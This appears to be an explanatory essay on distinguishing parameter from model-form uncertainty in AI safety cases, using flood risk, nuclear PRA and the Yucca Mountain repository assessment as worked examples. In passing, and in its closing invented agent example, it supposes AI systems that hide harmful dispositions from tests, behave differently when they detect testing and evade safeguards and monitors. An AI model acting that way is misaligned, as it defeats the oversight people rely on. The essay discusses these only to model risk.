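# Separating parameter uncertainty from model-form uncertainty in long-horizon safety cases for AI

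## What a safety case claims and the kinds of uncertainty in it

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people should consider a system safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, and researchers and AI companies are working out how to write them for advanced AI systems. Some of the harm an AI system could do would appear only years after its release. A safety case about such harm has to rest on a risk model, which describes the routes from the system to the harm and gives a probability for each. Nobody can wait for the outcome to find out whether the model was right.

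Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a risk model. Model-form uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty, is doubt about the model's structure, which may leave out a cause or connect the causes incorrectly. The two call for different evidence, so an assessor who doesn't separate them can spend a large budget on data that doesn't reduce the larger uncertainty.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the UK nuclear industry, which introduced it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals instead of prescribing the means, and operators had to show how they met those goals. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The paper also reports a long-standing criticism that robust evidence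 of the method's effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

### A claim that nobody can check by waiting

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case for a large language model that anyone with a free online account could use. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and defines unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer argues from inability, claiming that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried because it stays below a set of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results for those capabilities, a report from outside red-teamers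 (people who try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour) and a record of expert advice on where to set the red lines.

A safety case also needs a scope, the conditions under which its argument holds. In the sketch, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training, and must write a new case once those allowances run out. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

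A statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred at three divided by the length of the record. Bringing that limit down to the one-in-ten-million figure, which is a rate per year, would therefore take some 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

The horizon is the period after deployment over which the safety claim is supposed to hold. A longer horizon makes the claim harder to test because harm can be delayed as well as rare. Suppose a coding assistant introduces subtle security flaws into the software of hospitals and power grids, and nobody exploits them for six years. The first five years without an incident would be very weak evidence about the risk from those flaws. If the harm is irreversible, people would discover the error in the safety case too late for a correction to help. Meanwhile, the developer retrains the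 model, customers connect it to new tools and attackers get better, so even a long record without incidents would mostly concern earlier versions in earlier conditions. Engineers who assess nuclear waste repositories have the same problem over much longer periods.

An expiry date like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch helps when the developer can end the problem by withdrawing the old version, but it doesn't fix flaws already in other people's software.

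The risk model stands in for observation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. It argues that a safety case should draw on a risk model and cannot replace one. It adds that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only an AI model's capabilities, and a capability score is an input to a risk model, far from an estimate of harm and its likelihood.

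### Five kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a couple want to buy a house beside a river, and want to know the chance that it floods during their 25-year mortgage. The town has a hundred years of records with two floods in them. (All the figures are invented.)

**Aleatory uncertainty** is chance variation that would remain even if the model and its inputs were known exactly. Even if the couple knew that the chance of a flood was 2% every year, they could not predict which years would have one. The chance of at least one flood in 25 years would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

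**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge. The couple don't actually know that the chance is 2%, and their ignorance takes several forms.

**Parameter uncertainty** is uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs, given the model's structure. Two floods in a hundred years are compatible with a yearly chance of about 0.2% to 7% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the chance of a flood within 25 years between 6% and 84%. Even this wide range depends on the assumption that the chance is the same every year.

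**Model-form uncertainty** is uncertainty about which causes, dependencies and equations the model should contain. Suppose a builder covered the fields upstream with roofs and car parks twenty years ago, and both floods came afterwards. If the paving matters, the relevant record is two floods in twenty years, which gives a 10% chance of flooding each year and about a 93% chance of at least one flood over the mortgage. The couple are using the same records as before, but with a different explanation of why the river floods.

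**Completeness uncertainty** is the part of model-form uncertainty that concerns routes to harm nobody has put in any model. Both calculations cover only water coming over the bank. The house could also flood because a water main bursts under the road, or in some way that neither the couple nor their surveyor has thought of. The couple can ask the water company about the main, but they have nobody to ask about a route they haven't thought of.

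Model-form uncertainty and parameter uncertainty are therefore both kinds of epistemic uncertainty. When people contrast "epistemic" with "model-form" uncertainty, they usually mean uncertainty within a model's structure as opposed to uncertainty about the structure.

Machine learning terminology makes it harder to distinguish parameter uncertainty from model-form uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses "model uncertainty" to mean all epistemic uncertainty, including uncertainty about parameters, whereas nuclear engineers use the term only for the structural part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that existing discussions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are incoherent because a two-way split cannot express all the distinct quantities that researchers care about.

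### Where the lines fall

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The couple treat each year's rain as random, while a meteorologist with satellite data would treat some of the same uncertainty as reducible, and neither is mistaken. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* accepts this view for many practical sources of uncertainty but finds clear limits to it in fundamental physics.

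Misclassifying uncertainty can change the answer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may not notice. Suppose two content filters share a design, and there is a 90% chance that the design almost never fails and a 10% chance that it fails on one request in ten. Averaged over that uncertainty, each filter fails 1% of the time. An analyst who treats the 1% as pure chance will multiply the two rates and get a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. But the filters share a design, so if one is bad, both are. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times higher, even if the two filters fail independently once the true failure rate is fixed.

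Nuclear regulators call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises whenever analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often accidents such as core damage will happen at a plant.

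NUREG-1855 also divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Its parameters are quantities such as a component's failure rate or the probability of a human error, and analysts express their uncertainty about each as a probability distribution. Model uncertainty arises when several modelling approaches are available and none is clearly more correct than the others. For example, an analyst may not know whether a given accident requires one working pump or two. This uncertainty concerns the model's logic, so a better estimate of how often pumps fail will not resolve it. Analysts usually choose one approach and check how much the result changes under the alternatives. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts could instead assign each alternative a probability, but seldom do.

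The NRC lists completeness uncertainty as a separate kind, but it belongs under model form in the sense that a missing route to harm is also a fault in the model's structure. The NRC's distinction between known and unknown omissions is more useful. If a plant is known to have no earthquake analysis, for example, the operator can do a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing piece would not matter much. No such calculation is possible for a failure that nobody has imagined, so the NRC relies instead on safety margins, layers of defence and monitoring after the decision.

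*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) generalises the point. Varying the inputs explores only one class of model, and averaging over several models covers only those the analyst listed. No method that works within the analyst's frame can detect what was left out of it.

### A working test

Definitions like these are hard to apply to a real list of doubts. In a more practical test, a doubt is about a parameter if more data of the same kind, from the same source, would settle it. It is about model form if assessors would interpret the same data differently under another model structure.

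In the river example, another century of older records would narrow the range for the yearly chance, provided that the chance has never changed. If the paving changed it, even a thousand years of records from before the paving would not give the couple the figure they need.

Three doubts from AI safety cases come out as follows.

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 harmful requests and the model complies with 30 of them. The estimated failure rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.20% to 0.43%. With a million requests and 3,000 failures, the interval would run from 0.29% to 0.31%. The uncertainty about how often the model complies with requests of this kind is parameter uncertainty, because collecting more of the same data reduces it.

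Uncertainty about whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in deployment is model-form uncertainty, because it concerns the structure of the relationship between the two. If the AI responds to a request in the same way wherever the request comes from, every clean test is evidence about deployment. If its behaviour depends on features that differ between tests and real use, such as the length of the conversation or the tools available, an assessor should expect the same clean tests whether or not deployment is safe, so the tests can't distinguish the two cases.

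Whether two safeguards fail together is also a question of model form. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer trains the model to be harmless, and a second AI system watches for violations and flags them to staff. Suppose separate tests show that each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both safeguards fail on one request in 10,000. If the same disguised wording gets past both, the joint rate could be as high as one in 100. The measured rates are consistent with either figure, and more separate tests of each safeguard would not show which is right.

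The safeguards also show how a structural doubt can become a doubt about a parameter. If the developer collects a different kind of data, by running the same attacks against both safeguards at once and counting the joint failures, the degree of dependence becomes a quantity that more such data can estimate more precisely, at least for attacks of that sort. Whether next year's attackers will use similar attacks is another structural question.

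Nuclear analysts can sometimes avoid weighing alternative models, an option that AI developers mostly lack. Drouin and colleagues list the treatment of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components, among the assumptions that analysts make to deal with model uncertainty. But they allow an analyst to adopt a "consensus model", one with a published basis, peer review and wide adoption, without considering alternatives, and they name two such methods for common-cause failure. The analyst must still account for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as still in its infancy, and it is hard to see what comparable consensus model an AI developer could cite.

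The test does not always give a clear answer. Drouin and colleagues concede that no precise line separates model from parameter uncertainty, since changing a parameter's value can subtly change the model's form. For instance, setting a model's dependence term to zero makes it the model in which the safeguards fail independently. Data of the same kind can also bear on structure without settling it. If the paving made no difference, the chance that both floods would fall in the last twenty years of the hundred would be only one in 25, which ought to worry the couple. But the test sorts doubts by the evidence that would resolve them, which matters more than a clean taxonomy to someone deciding what to do next.

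### What goes wrong when the two are merged

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it. By the rule of thumb above, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. The developer then runs 100,000 tests, again with no failures, and the limit drops to 0.003%. The interval in the safety case is now a hundred times narrower, and a reader could easily conclude that the developer knows a hundred times more about the risk.

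Now suppose a reviewer sees a one in twenty chance that the system behaves differently outside the tests, and thinks that in that case it would fail once in every hundred uses. This possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, to the failure rate the reviewer should expect in deployment, which is about seventeen times the new upper limit. The reviewer would expect clean tests whether or not the system behaves differently outside them, so 100,000 clean tests barely change the one in twenty chance.

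More tests were worth running at first because, with 1,000 tests, the 0.3% upper limit was larger than the other figure, an average of 0.05%. The limit falls to 0.05% at about 6,000 tests, and further testing then reduces the smaller of the two uncertainties. This comparison is rough because one figure is an upper limit and the other is an average. A single interval that merges the two uncertainties doesn't show when this change happens. Widening the interval to allow for "model error" reflects the size of the uncertainty more honestly, but the reader still can't tell whether the developer should next run more tests or study how the system behaves in real use.

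AI developers cannot count on time to resolve their uncertainty about advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is largely epistemic and is likely to persist as long as developers build systems the way they do now. Some of the causes they give look fixable. There is little historical data on AI harms, but records accumulate over time. The analysis of AI risk has large gaps. Outside researchers often lack access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, though companies can grant it.

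Their other reasons are more fundamental. Engineers design an aircraft from parts whose function they understand, whereas developers "grow" an AI model by using automatic optimisation to fit billions or trillions of numbers to data, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained model works, has so far had limited results. Observing a model in the laboratory is also unlikely to show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere or how it will interact with users and other AI systems.

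Touzet and colleagues base their argument on how the systems are made and do not measure how large the resulting uncertainty is. They argue about epistemic uncertainty in general, without separating parameters from model form. By the working test, though, the missing blueprint and the gap between laboratory and world are mostly matters of model form, because a developer could fill in every missing failure rate and still not know whether a test result carries over to deployment at all.

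## How nuclear waste repositories are assessed without observing the outcome

Long-lived radioactive waste typically stays harmful for hundreds of thousands of years. Specialists in many countries consider deep burial the best way to deal with it, but regulators must decide whether to license a repository long before anyone could see whether it leaks. Engineers have been developing methods for making that decision since at least the 1980s.

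*Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste* (Swift, 2016) reviews those methods. US rules limit releases from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, for 10,000 years. The rules for the repository formerly proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada cover a million years, as do Swedish assessments of candidate sites. Engineers call the calculation of what happens over such a period a safety assessment or performance assessment. It is one part of the safety case, just as Touzet and colleagues want a risk model to be one part of an AI safety case.

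An assessment has four parts. Assessors describe the waste, the rock and the planned facility; choose scenarios for the future; build computer models of the physical processes; and link those models into one model of the whole system. In practice, they work on all four together and repeat them over many years, using each round of results to help decide what to study next.

No amount of study can answer some of the questions, such as how people near the site will live in 10,000 years, so regulators or assessors have to assume an answer. They usually assume that these people will live in a way that exposes them to at least as much risk as today's residents face, and that they will no longer know about the danger.

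### From a list of possibilities to a set of scenarios

Assessors begin by listing features, events and processes that might affect the repository. A feature is an object, structure or condition, such as a fault in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, is brief compared with the assessment period, while a process, such as corrosion, continues for much or all of it. Swift considers this classification secondary because assessors must evaluate every item regardless of its category.

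*Scenario Development in Safety Assessment* (Kuhlman, Bartol and colleagues) traces the approach to the development of WIPP in the 1980s. Since the 1960s, reactor engineers had used event trees and fault trees, which set out the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Repository engineers wanted an alternative because they knew much less about the initial state of the rock and had to consider many more possible futures. Assessors now often start from a list published by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, and cut its hundreds of entries down to those that matter for their site and design.

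Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's criteria for Yucca Mountain, an assessor may leave an item out of the assessment if its annual probability is below one in 100 million or if omitting it would not significantly change the results. The effect of the probability threshold depends on the horizon. An event with exactly that probability has a one in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years and about a one in 100 chance within a million. If an assessor excluded fifty independent events that only just qualified, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them happened within a million years. Most of them might do little harm, but an assessor who relies on the probability criterion alone hasn't shown that.

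Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. According to Swift, assessors document how they compiled it and their reasons for each exclusion, so that a critic who thinks of a new possibility can check whether it falls under something they have already evaluated. They also draw diagrams or matrices of how the items affect one another, which can reveal interactions that nobody noticed when considering the items separately. These methods help mainly with omissions that somebody can name.

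The remaining items go into scenarios. In the base scenario, the repository works as its designers intend. Alternative scenarios depart from this in plausible ways, such as a shaft seal failing early or somebody accidentally drilling into the waste. Kuhlman and colleagues also describe "what if" scenarios, which may be very unlikely or even impossible, such as several barriers failing early at the same time. Assessors use these to find out how much the system can withstand. They normally leave them out of the final total, and a repository can exceed the dose limit in one of them and still comply with the rules.

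Assessors can build a scenario up from the list, or they can start from a failure and work out its consequences. In the second approach, they may suppose that a container fails early without modelling corrosion or any other cause. This partly addresses completeness uncertainty, because they can learn how bad an early failure would be even if nobody listed its cause, but they still don't know how likely it is. Kuhlman and colleagues warn that someone who uses only this approach may consider just the failures they intuitively expect. Almost all national programmes combine the two approaches.

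### Different models of the same site

Swift uses a classification from a 2003 textbook by Chapman and McCombie, which divides uncertainty into four types. Two are model and parameter uncertainty, as in the previous section. The third, system uncertainty, comes from incomplete knowledge of the site. The fourth, scenario uncertainty, concerns whether the set of scenarios is comprehensive, so it is close to completeness uncertainty.

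Before analysts write any equations, they choose a conceptual model, which is a description of what physically happens at the site. One geologist might think that rainwater soaks slowly through the pores of the rock above a repository, while another thinks that some of it runs quickly down cracks. These alternative conceptual models lead to different equations and different searches for evidence.

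To handle the disagreement, an assessor can calculate the consequences under each description, give each description a weight, and add up the consequences in proportion to the weights. Swift's example has two scenarios, one in which the waste's escape route is highly permeable and one in which it is not. The alternative is to run the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, put all the uncertainty in its analysis of Yucca Mountain into weighted scenarios. Early million-year analyses by the US Department of Energy did almost the opposite, using one scenario and random sampling for everything.

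Most assessors use a few scenarios for major events and sample the other uncertainties separately within each. Otherwise, an event as rare as a volcanic eruption would occur in so few random runs that an analyst might need millions of them to get a stable average.

An assessor can sometimes avoid choosing between models by making a pessimistic assumption. In the 1996 assessment of WIPP, analysts assumed that nothing would slow radioactive material as it moved through certain layers in the salt. Even then the layers were not a significant route out, so the analysts did not need an experimental programme to measure how much the rock would delay the material.

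Making pessimistic assumptions is a safe approach only if the assessor knows which assumptions are pessimistic. More water flowing through a repository could carry away more waste, but it could also keep the metal containers cooler and in less corrosive water, which might make them last longer. An assessor who chose a high flow rate to be safe could therefore underestimate the risk. Pessimism can also limit what assessors learn, because a model that assumes containers fail immediately can't be used to tell whether a better container would help.

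### The calculation for Yucca Mountain

In 2008, the Department of Energy applied for a licence to build the Yucca Mountain repository. It planned to place the waste in metal packages with an outer layer of corrosion-resistant alloy, under metal shields to keep off dripping water. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment* (Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, 2011) describes the assessment that supported the application.

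The assessment kept aleatory and epistemic uncertainty apart from the start. Its analysts used probabilities to describe future events, including early failures of packages and shields, earthquakes and volcanic activity. Their model of the repository's behaviour calculated a radiation dose for any particular future. They then assigned probability distributions to 392 inputs that they treated as having fixed but unknown values.

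The analysis of volcanic events at the repository combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The analysts did not know the true frequency of these events, so they gave it a probability distribution between zero and about 7.8 in ten million per year. For any one frequency, the date of an event was still random. At the highest frequency in that range, the chance of at least one event is 0.8% in 10,000 years and about 54% in a million years.

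The analysts drew 300 sets of values for the 392 inputs. For each set, they calculated the dose averaged over the possible chance events:

D(t | eᵢ) = the average, over all chance events, of the dose in year t, given input set eᵢ

This was the inner part of the calculation, and the outer part repeated it for every set. The result was 300 curves of dose against time. Each curve already allows for chance, so the spread between the curves shows how much the answer depends on what the analysts did not know about the inputs. The average of the curves, which the regulator compares with the dose limit, is:

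mean dose in year t = (1/300) × [D(t | e₁) + D(t | e₂) + … + D(t | e₃₀₀)]

The assessment explored 392 inputs with only 300 runs. Hansen, Brooks and colleagues report in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* that the analysts checked whether this was enough by repeating the exercise three times with independent samples, using a near-final version of the model. The three samples gave similar averages and spreads, which shows that 300 runs were enough to find out what the model implied, though not that the model was right.

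A regulator also has to decide which summary of the curves to use. The EPA originally set limits only for the first 10,000 years, until a court ruled that it had ignored the National Academy of Sciences' advice to cover the whole period of geological stability, about a million years. The EPA then proposed limiting the median dose after the first 10,000 years to 350 millirem a year, but the final rule limited the mean dose to 100 millirem a year instead. Suppose (with invented figures) that 290 of the 300 curves gave a dose of 1 in some year and the other ten gave 1,000. The median would be 1 and the mean about 34. The ten high curves, which represent a 3% chance of a very bad outcome, would have little effect on the median but would account for almost all of the mean.

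Hansen and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the dose was large, but that its mean and median were below the limits, including the median limit proposed at the time. Most of the dose came from earthquake shaking and from magma entering the repository.

Sensitivity analysis then identified the inputs that caused most of the uncertainty. Over the first 20,000 years, the dominant input was the stress at which the packages' alloy starts to crack. Its range was only 90 to 105% of the alloy's yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. Over a million years, the most important inputs were this cracking threshold, the frequency of volcanic events, and the effect of temperature on corrosion. The inputs that governed water movement had smaller effects.

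The 300 runs varied the inputs but kept many structural assumptions fixed. Helton and colleagues explain that the model assumed any damaging episode of shaking would damage every package equally. It also added up the doses from different kinds of disruption, assuming that interactions between them would not matter much. If, for example, an earthquake did far more damage because some shields had already failed, no choice of values for the 392 inputs would have shown it. The analysts documented their reasons for adding the doses, but a reviewer has to judge those reasons separately from the spread of the curves.

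Some of the 392 inputs were switches. One selected a low, medium or high corrosion rate, and another selected one of four sets of conditions for how much water entered the mountain. These choices mostly concerned quantities, but a switch could also select between conceptual models if someone had built them.

### An input that the analysts held fixed

Earthquake shaking contributed most of the dose in the 2008 assessment, but earthquake frequency did not appear in the ranking of uncertain inputs. The analysts described that frequency with a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking will exceed each level of strength. They used a single average curve throughout, and an input that is held fixed cannot add to the spread of the results, no matter how uncertain its true value is.

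*Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* (Helton and Sallaberry, 2011), a follow-up paper with the same main title, repeated the earthquake calculation with five possible hazard curves. It gave the middle curve a probability of 35%, the two on either side 22.5% each and the outer two 10% each, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how much each input contributed to the variation in the earthquake dose at 10,000 years, calculated using the ranks of the values.

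| Input | One fixed hazard curve | Five possible hazard curves |
|---|---|---|
| Stress at which the alloy starts to crack | 88% | 61% |
| Earthquake hazard curve | could not appear | 28% |

The hazard curve, absent from the original ranking, became the second most important input. The wider range of results included more very low doses, so fixing the curve had not simply made the repository look safer. But someone who used the original ranking to decide what to study would have funded research on the alloy and had no reason to fund any on earthquakes.

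This was mostly parameter uncertainty by the working test in the previous section, since the model already included earthquakes and only their frequency was in doubt. Helton and Sallaberry could correct it by rerunning the existing model with four or five extra curves. A missing physical process would have been much harder to correct, because someone would first have had to think of it and add it to the model.

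### Sending the results back to the site

Rankings like these are meant to guide fieldwork and laboratory research. Swift describes how early rounds of an assessment can confirm which uncertainties contribute most to the total and show where existing knowledge is good enough. If a pessimistic calculation shows that a process cannot matter, or if varying an input across its whole range barely changes the dose, the programme can spend its money on something else.

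Swift does not expect research to remove all epistemic uncertainty. In principle, engineers could always drill more holes and test more rock, but he argues that they need not if an assessment that already allows for the uncertainty shows acceptable performance.

He also warns that any ranking depends on the models and distributions that produced it. A model can show sensitivity only to the uncertainties included in it, and changing the model may change the order. He therefore wants assessors to recheck excluded items in every round, in case new information has undermined the reasons for leaving them out. Simplifying the model creates a similar problem, because once an analyst removes a process, the model cannot show whether that process matters.

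The loop works best for uncertainty that the model already represents. Evidence about the model's structure often has to come from observations made specifically to test it. In a well-documented example at Yucca Mountain, scientists looked for traces of nuclear weapons tests deep inside the rock.

### Chlorine from weapons tests

The repository would have been above the water table, with 200 to 300 metres of rock between it and the surface. How fast water gets through that rock affects how soon it could reach the packages and carry waste away. In the late 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory took samples from the walls of an eight-kilometre tunnel in the mountain to test whether a layer of softer volcanic rock blocked water from moving down, whether the water in the pores of the rock below that layer was almost stagnant, and whether there were fast routes at particular places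 along faults.

The scientists used chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine. Atmospheric nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s produced a large pulse of it, which fell to the ground. If a sample had more than 1,250 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion chlorine atoms, the scientists took this as a sign that it contained some water from after the tests.

Paces and Roback (2006), in *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, report that 37 of the 288 Los Alamos samples, or 13%, were above that level. If the interpretation was correct, small amounts of water had travelled 200 to 300 metres in about 50 years, an average of at least four metres a year. That speed would be hard to reconcile with a model in which all the water seeps slowly through pores, and better estimates of the seepage rate would not help. *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain* (2003) describes the data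 as a way to test conceptual models of the flow.

The Department of Energy asked the US Geological Survey to check the finding. Its team drilled 50 new boreholes across two of the zones where Los Alamos had found high values. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed the first samples, but its method of extracting the chlorine pulverised the rock and released too much of the rock's own chlorine, which diluted any signal from the surface. The team then developed a gentler method, which gave 34 results between 137 and 615 on the same scale, with an average of 326. All 34 were far below the level that indicates water from after the weapons tests.

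Los Alamos and the Geological Survey team also tested rock from the same short side tunnel near one of the faults. The Survey team's six samples, which Livermore analysed, gave values from 226 to 717, while Los Alamos's seven samples gave values from 1,016 to 8,558. But when both laboratories processed samples that the Geological Survey had prepared, their results agreed within the measurement error. This suggests that the disagreement arose earlier, when the rock was collected, crushed or prepared.

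The Geological Survey and Los Alamos also disagreed about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can reveal recent water. The Survey set the threshold for recent water at 2.0 units and Los Alamos set it at 1.4, so Los Alamos found recent water in more places. But some samples exceeded both thresholds, including one with 10.3 units, so the evidence for fast routes was not limited to the disputed chlorine measurements.

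The University of Nevada, Las Vegas then tried to settle the matter with new samples. *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (Cizdziel, 2006) reports that early results were unreasonably high, for reasons the team could not identify, and that it had to move to another laboratory. There it had time to analyse only seven of its rock samples from the tunnel. One from the Drill Hole Wash fault gave a value of 1,590, above the level that indicates recent water, but another from the same fault gave 1,160. An experimental variant of the method gave a borderline 1,250 for that fault, though this result did not meet the project's quality requirements.

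The team also got 920 from the Sundance fault, where the Los Alamos and Geological Survey results had conflicted. That is below the threshold but higher than any of the Geological Survey team's results from the new boreholes. Cizdziel thought the generally lower values might mean that some of the Los Alamos results were too high, while the one clear detection supported the claim that fast routes exist. He thought there was too little data to decide between these interpretations, and the team had no time to repeat the measurements.

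He could not establish why the earlier teams had disagreed either. They had used up most of their samples. Others were in a rodent-infested trailer that someone had sprayed with chlorine bleach, so those samples were useless for measuring chlorine.

The high values were therefore disputed but not refuted. Given the evidence in the two 2006 reports, it would be reasonable to give substantial weight to a flow model with some fast routes and to keep a model without them as an alternative. The assessor could then run the full calculation with both models and compare the doses. The 2008 ranking, in which the inputs governing water had only small effects, could not replace this comparison, because it varied those inputs only within the assessment's own flow model, and the dispute was about whether such a model was right.

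### What carries over to AI and what does not

An AI developer could adopt much of the record-keeping used in repository assessments. It could publish a list of possible routes to harm, with a reason for every exclusion, so that outside researchers could check whether it had considered a particular route. It could also suppose that a safeguard fails without specifying the cause, as repository assessors do when they suppose that a container fails early. This would be especially useful for AI systems because developers understand so little about how they work internally. If the supposed failure leads to a catastrophe in the analysis, the developer learns that it relies heavily on that safeguard, even without knowing how the safeguard would fail.

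Swift argues that analysts shouldn't sample different designs as if they were random, because the uncertainty about the design disappears once someone builds the repository. A developer that hasn't decided whether to limit an AI system's access to the internet should likewise calculate the risk with and without the limit, because an average of the two would describe a system that nobody will release. The fate of the Yucca Mountain samples is a reason to keep old model versions and test records, so that another team can investigate when two evaluations disagree.

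The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves. Repository assessors disagree about where water flows, but they all rely on established physics and chemistry, which limits how much their models can differ. They can also study natural sites where similar processes have operated for a very long time. People who disagree about what an AI system will do in a new setting have no comparable theory to limit the possibilities, and no similar systems that have run for centuries.

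Rock also changes slowly, so a sample from the tunnel wall will usually still represent the site when the waste arrives, and the repository's design stays the same after it closes. An AI system and the tools connected to it can change within months. A repository programme can repeat its assessment for decades before making a final decision, whereas an AI company may have to finish a round of assessment before the next model replaces the one it is studying.

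Rock does not adapt to being tested. Livermore's first method disturbed the samples, but the scientists could find the fault and change the procedure. An AI system, however, may behave differently when it detects a test. People who want to misuse it can also study its safeguards and look for ways around them, so a result that was correct on the day of the test may later become misleading.

Repository assessors can usually leave out adaptation of this kind. Kuhlman and colleagues note that assessors often assume the future system will resemble the present one, for example by ignoring microbes that might evolve to destroy the engineered barriers. Swift reports that assessors generally treat deliberate sabotage in the distant future as beyond what environmental regulation can control. Assessors also assume what habits future people will have. In climate modelling, Kuhlman and colleagues observe,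 uncertainty about how much people will choose to emit tends to dominate the total uncertainty. AI risk is probably more like climate risk in this respect, since much of it depends on what users, attackers and competing companies decide to do. A developer who copied the repository exclusions along with the rest of the method would leave out some of the most important routes to harm.

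## Building the risk model and measuring parameter uncertainty

A regulator sets the dose limit used to assess a waste repository. An AI developer may have to set its own limit, and should do so before anyone builds a model, because the choice of harm, time horizon and threshold determines what the model has to calculate.

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to deploy an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, to maintain the networks of large organisations. The company claims that the mean probability of the agent causing a catastrophe during five years of this use is below 1 in 1,000. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

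The company doesn't know the true probability, so its assessors describe it with a distribution, and the claim is about the mean of that distribution. As at Yucca Mountain, a limit on the mean gives weight to a small chance that the risk is far higher than anyone expects. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over five years is about 1 in 5,000 a year, or 2,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. This example uses the looser limit to keep the numbers easy to follow, not to suggest how much risk people should accept.

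### From the claim to three events

In the example, a catastrophe happens if training leaves the agent with a harmful disposition that the tests missed, the agent acts on it within the five years, and the safeguards don't stop it. The risk is therefore:

risk = h × a × s

Here h is the chance of such a disposition, a is the chance that an agent with the disposition acts on it within the horizon, and s is the chance that the safeguards do not stop an agent that acts. Multiplying these is valid even if the events depend on one another, because a and s are each conditional on the previous step having happened. If agents that act also tend to be good at evading safeguards, the assessors have to estimate s for such agents.

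We can think of h as the share of agents that would have a hidden disposition if the company trained and tested a thousand of them in the same way. The company has only one agent, which either has the disposition or doesn't, but the assessors can still be unsure about that share, as they would be about any other quantity.

They could split these events further. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues, mainly at the AI risk-modelling organisation SaferAI, discuss how far to go. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a particular test. But a detailed model will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging a larger step as a whole. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they judge the small steps, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen.

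Murray and colleagues keep splitting steps until an expert could estimate each one. They leave out steps that the harm doesn't require and steps that would fail for a reason they have already counted. They also stop splitting a step when there is data on how often it succeeds but none on how it succeeds. A real safety case would probably need more than three events, but three are enough to show how uncertainty passes through the calculation.

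### A register of assumptions

Alongside the formula, the assessors keep a register of everything they have assumed. It resembles the repository assessors' record of exclusions, but it also covers what is in the model, and it marks each assumption as a matter of parameter, structure or completeness. Part of the company's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Kind | What could change it |
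|---|---|---|
| About 1% of agents from this training and testing process have a hidden harmful disposition | Parameter | Audits of more agents from the same process |
| The safeguards miss about one attempt in ten | Parameter | More staged attempts of the same kind |
| The agent behaves in tests as it would in deployment | Structure | A comparison of test records with records of real use |
| Learning that a is high would give no reason to think that s is high | Structure | Trials in which agents that choose to act also face the safeguards |
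| New tools do not make the agent more likely to act | Structure | Repeat tests with each new tool |
| Theft or deliberate misuse of the agent adds little risk | Completeness | A separate estimate for theft and misuse |
| Nobody has overlooked another route to catastrophe | Completeness | Incident reports and outside critics, though neither could confirm it |

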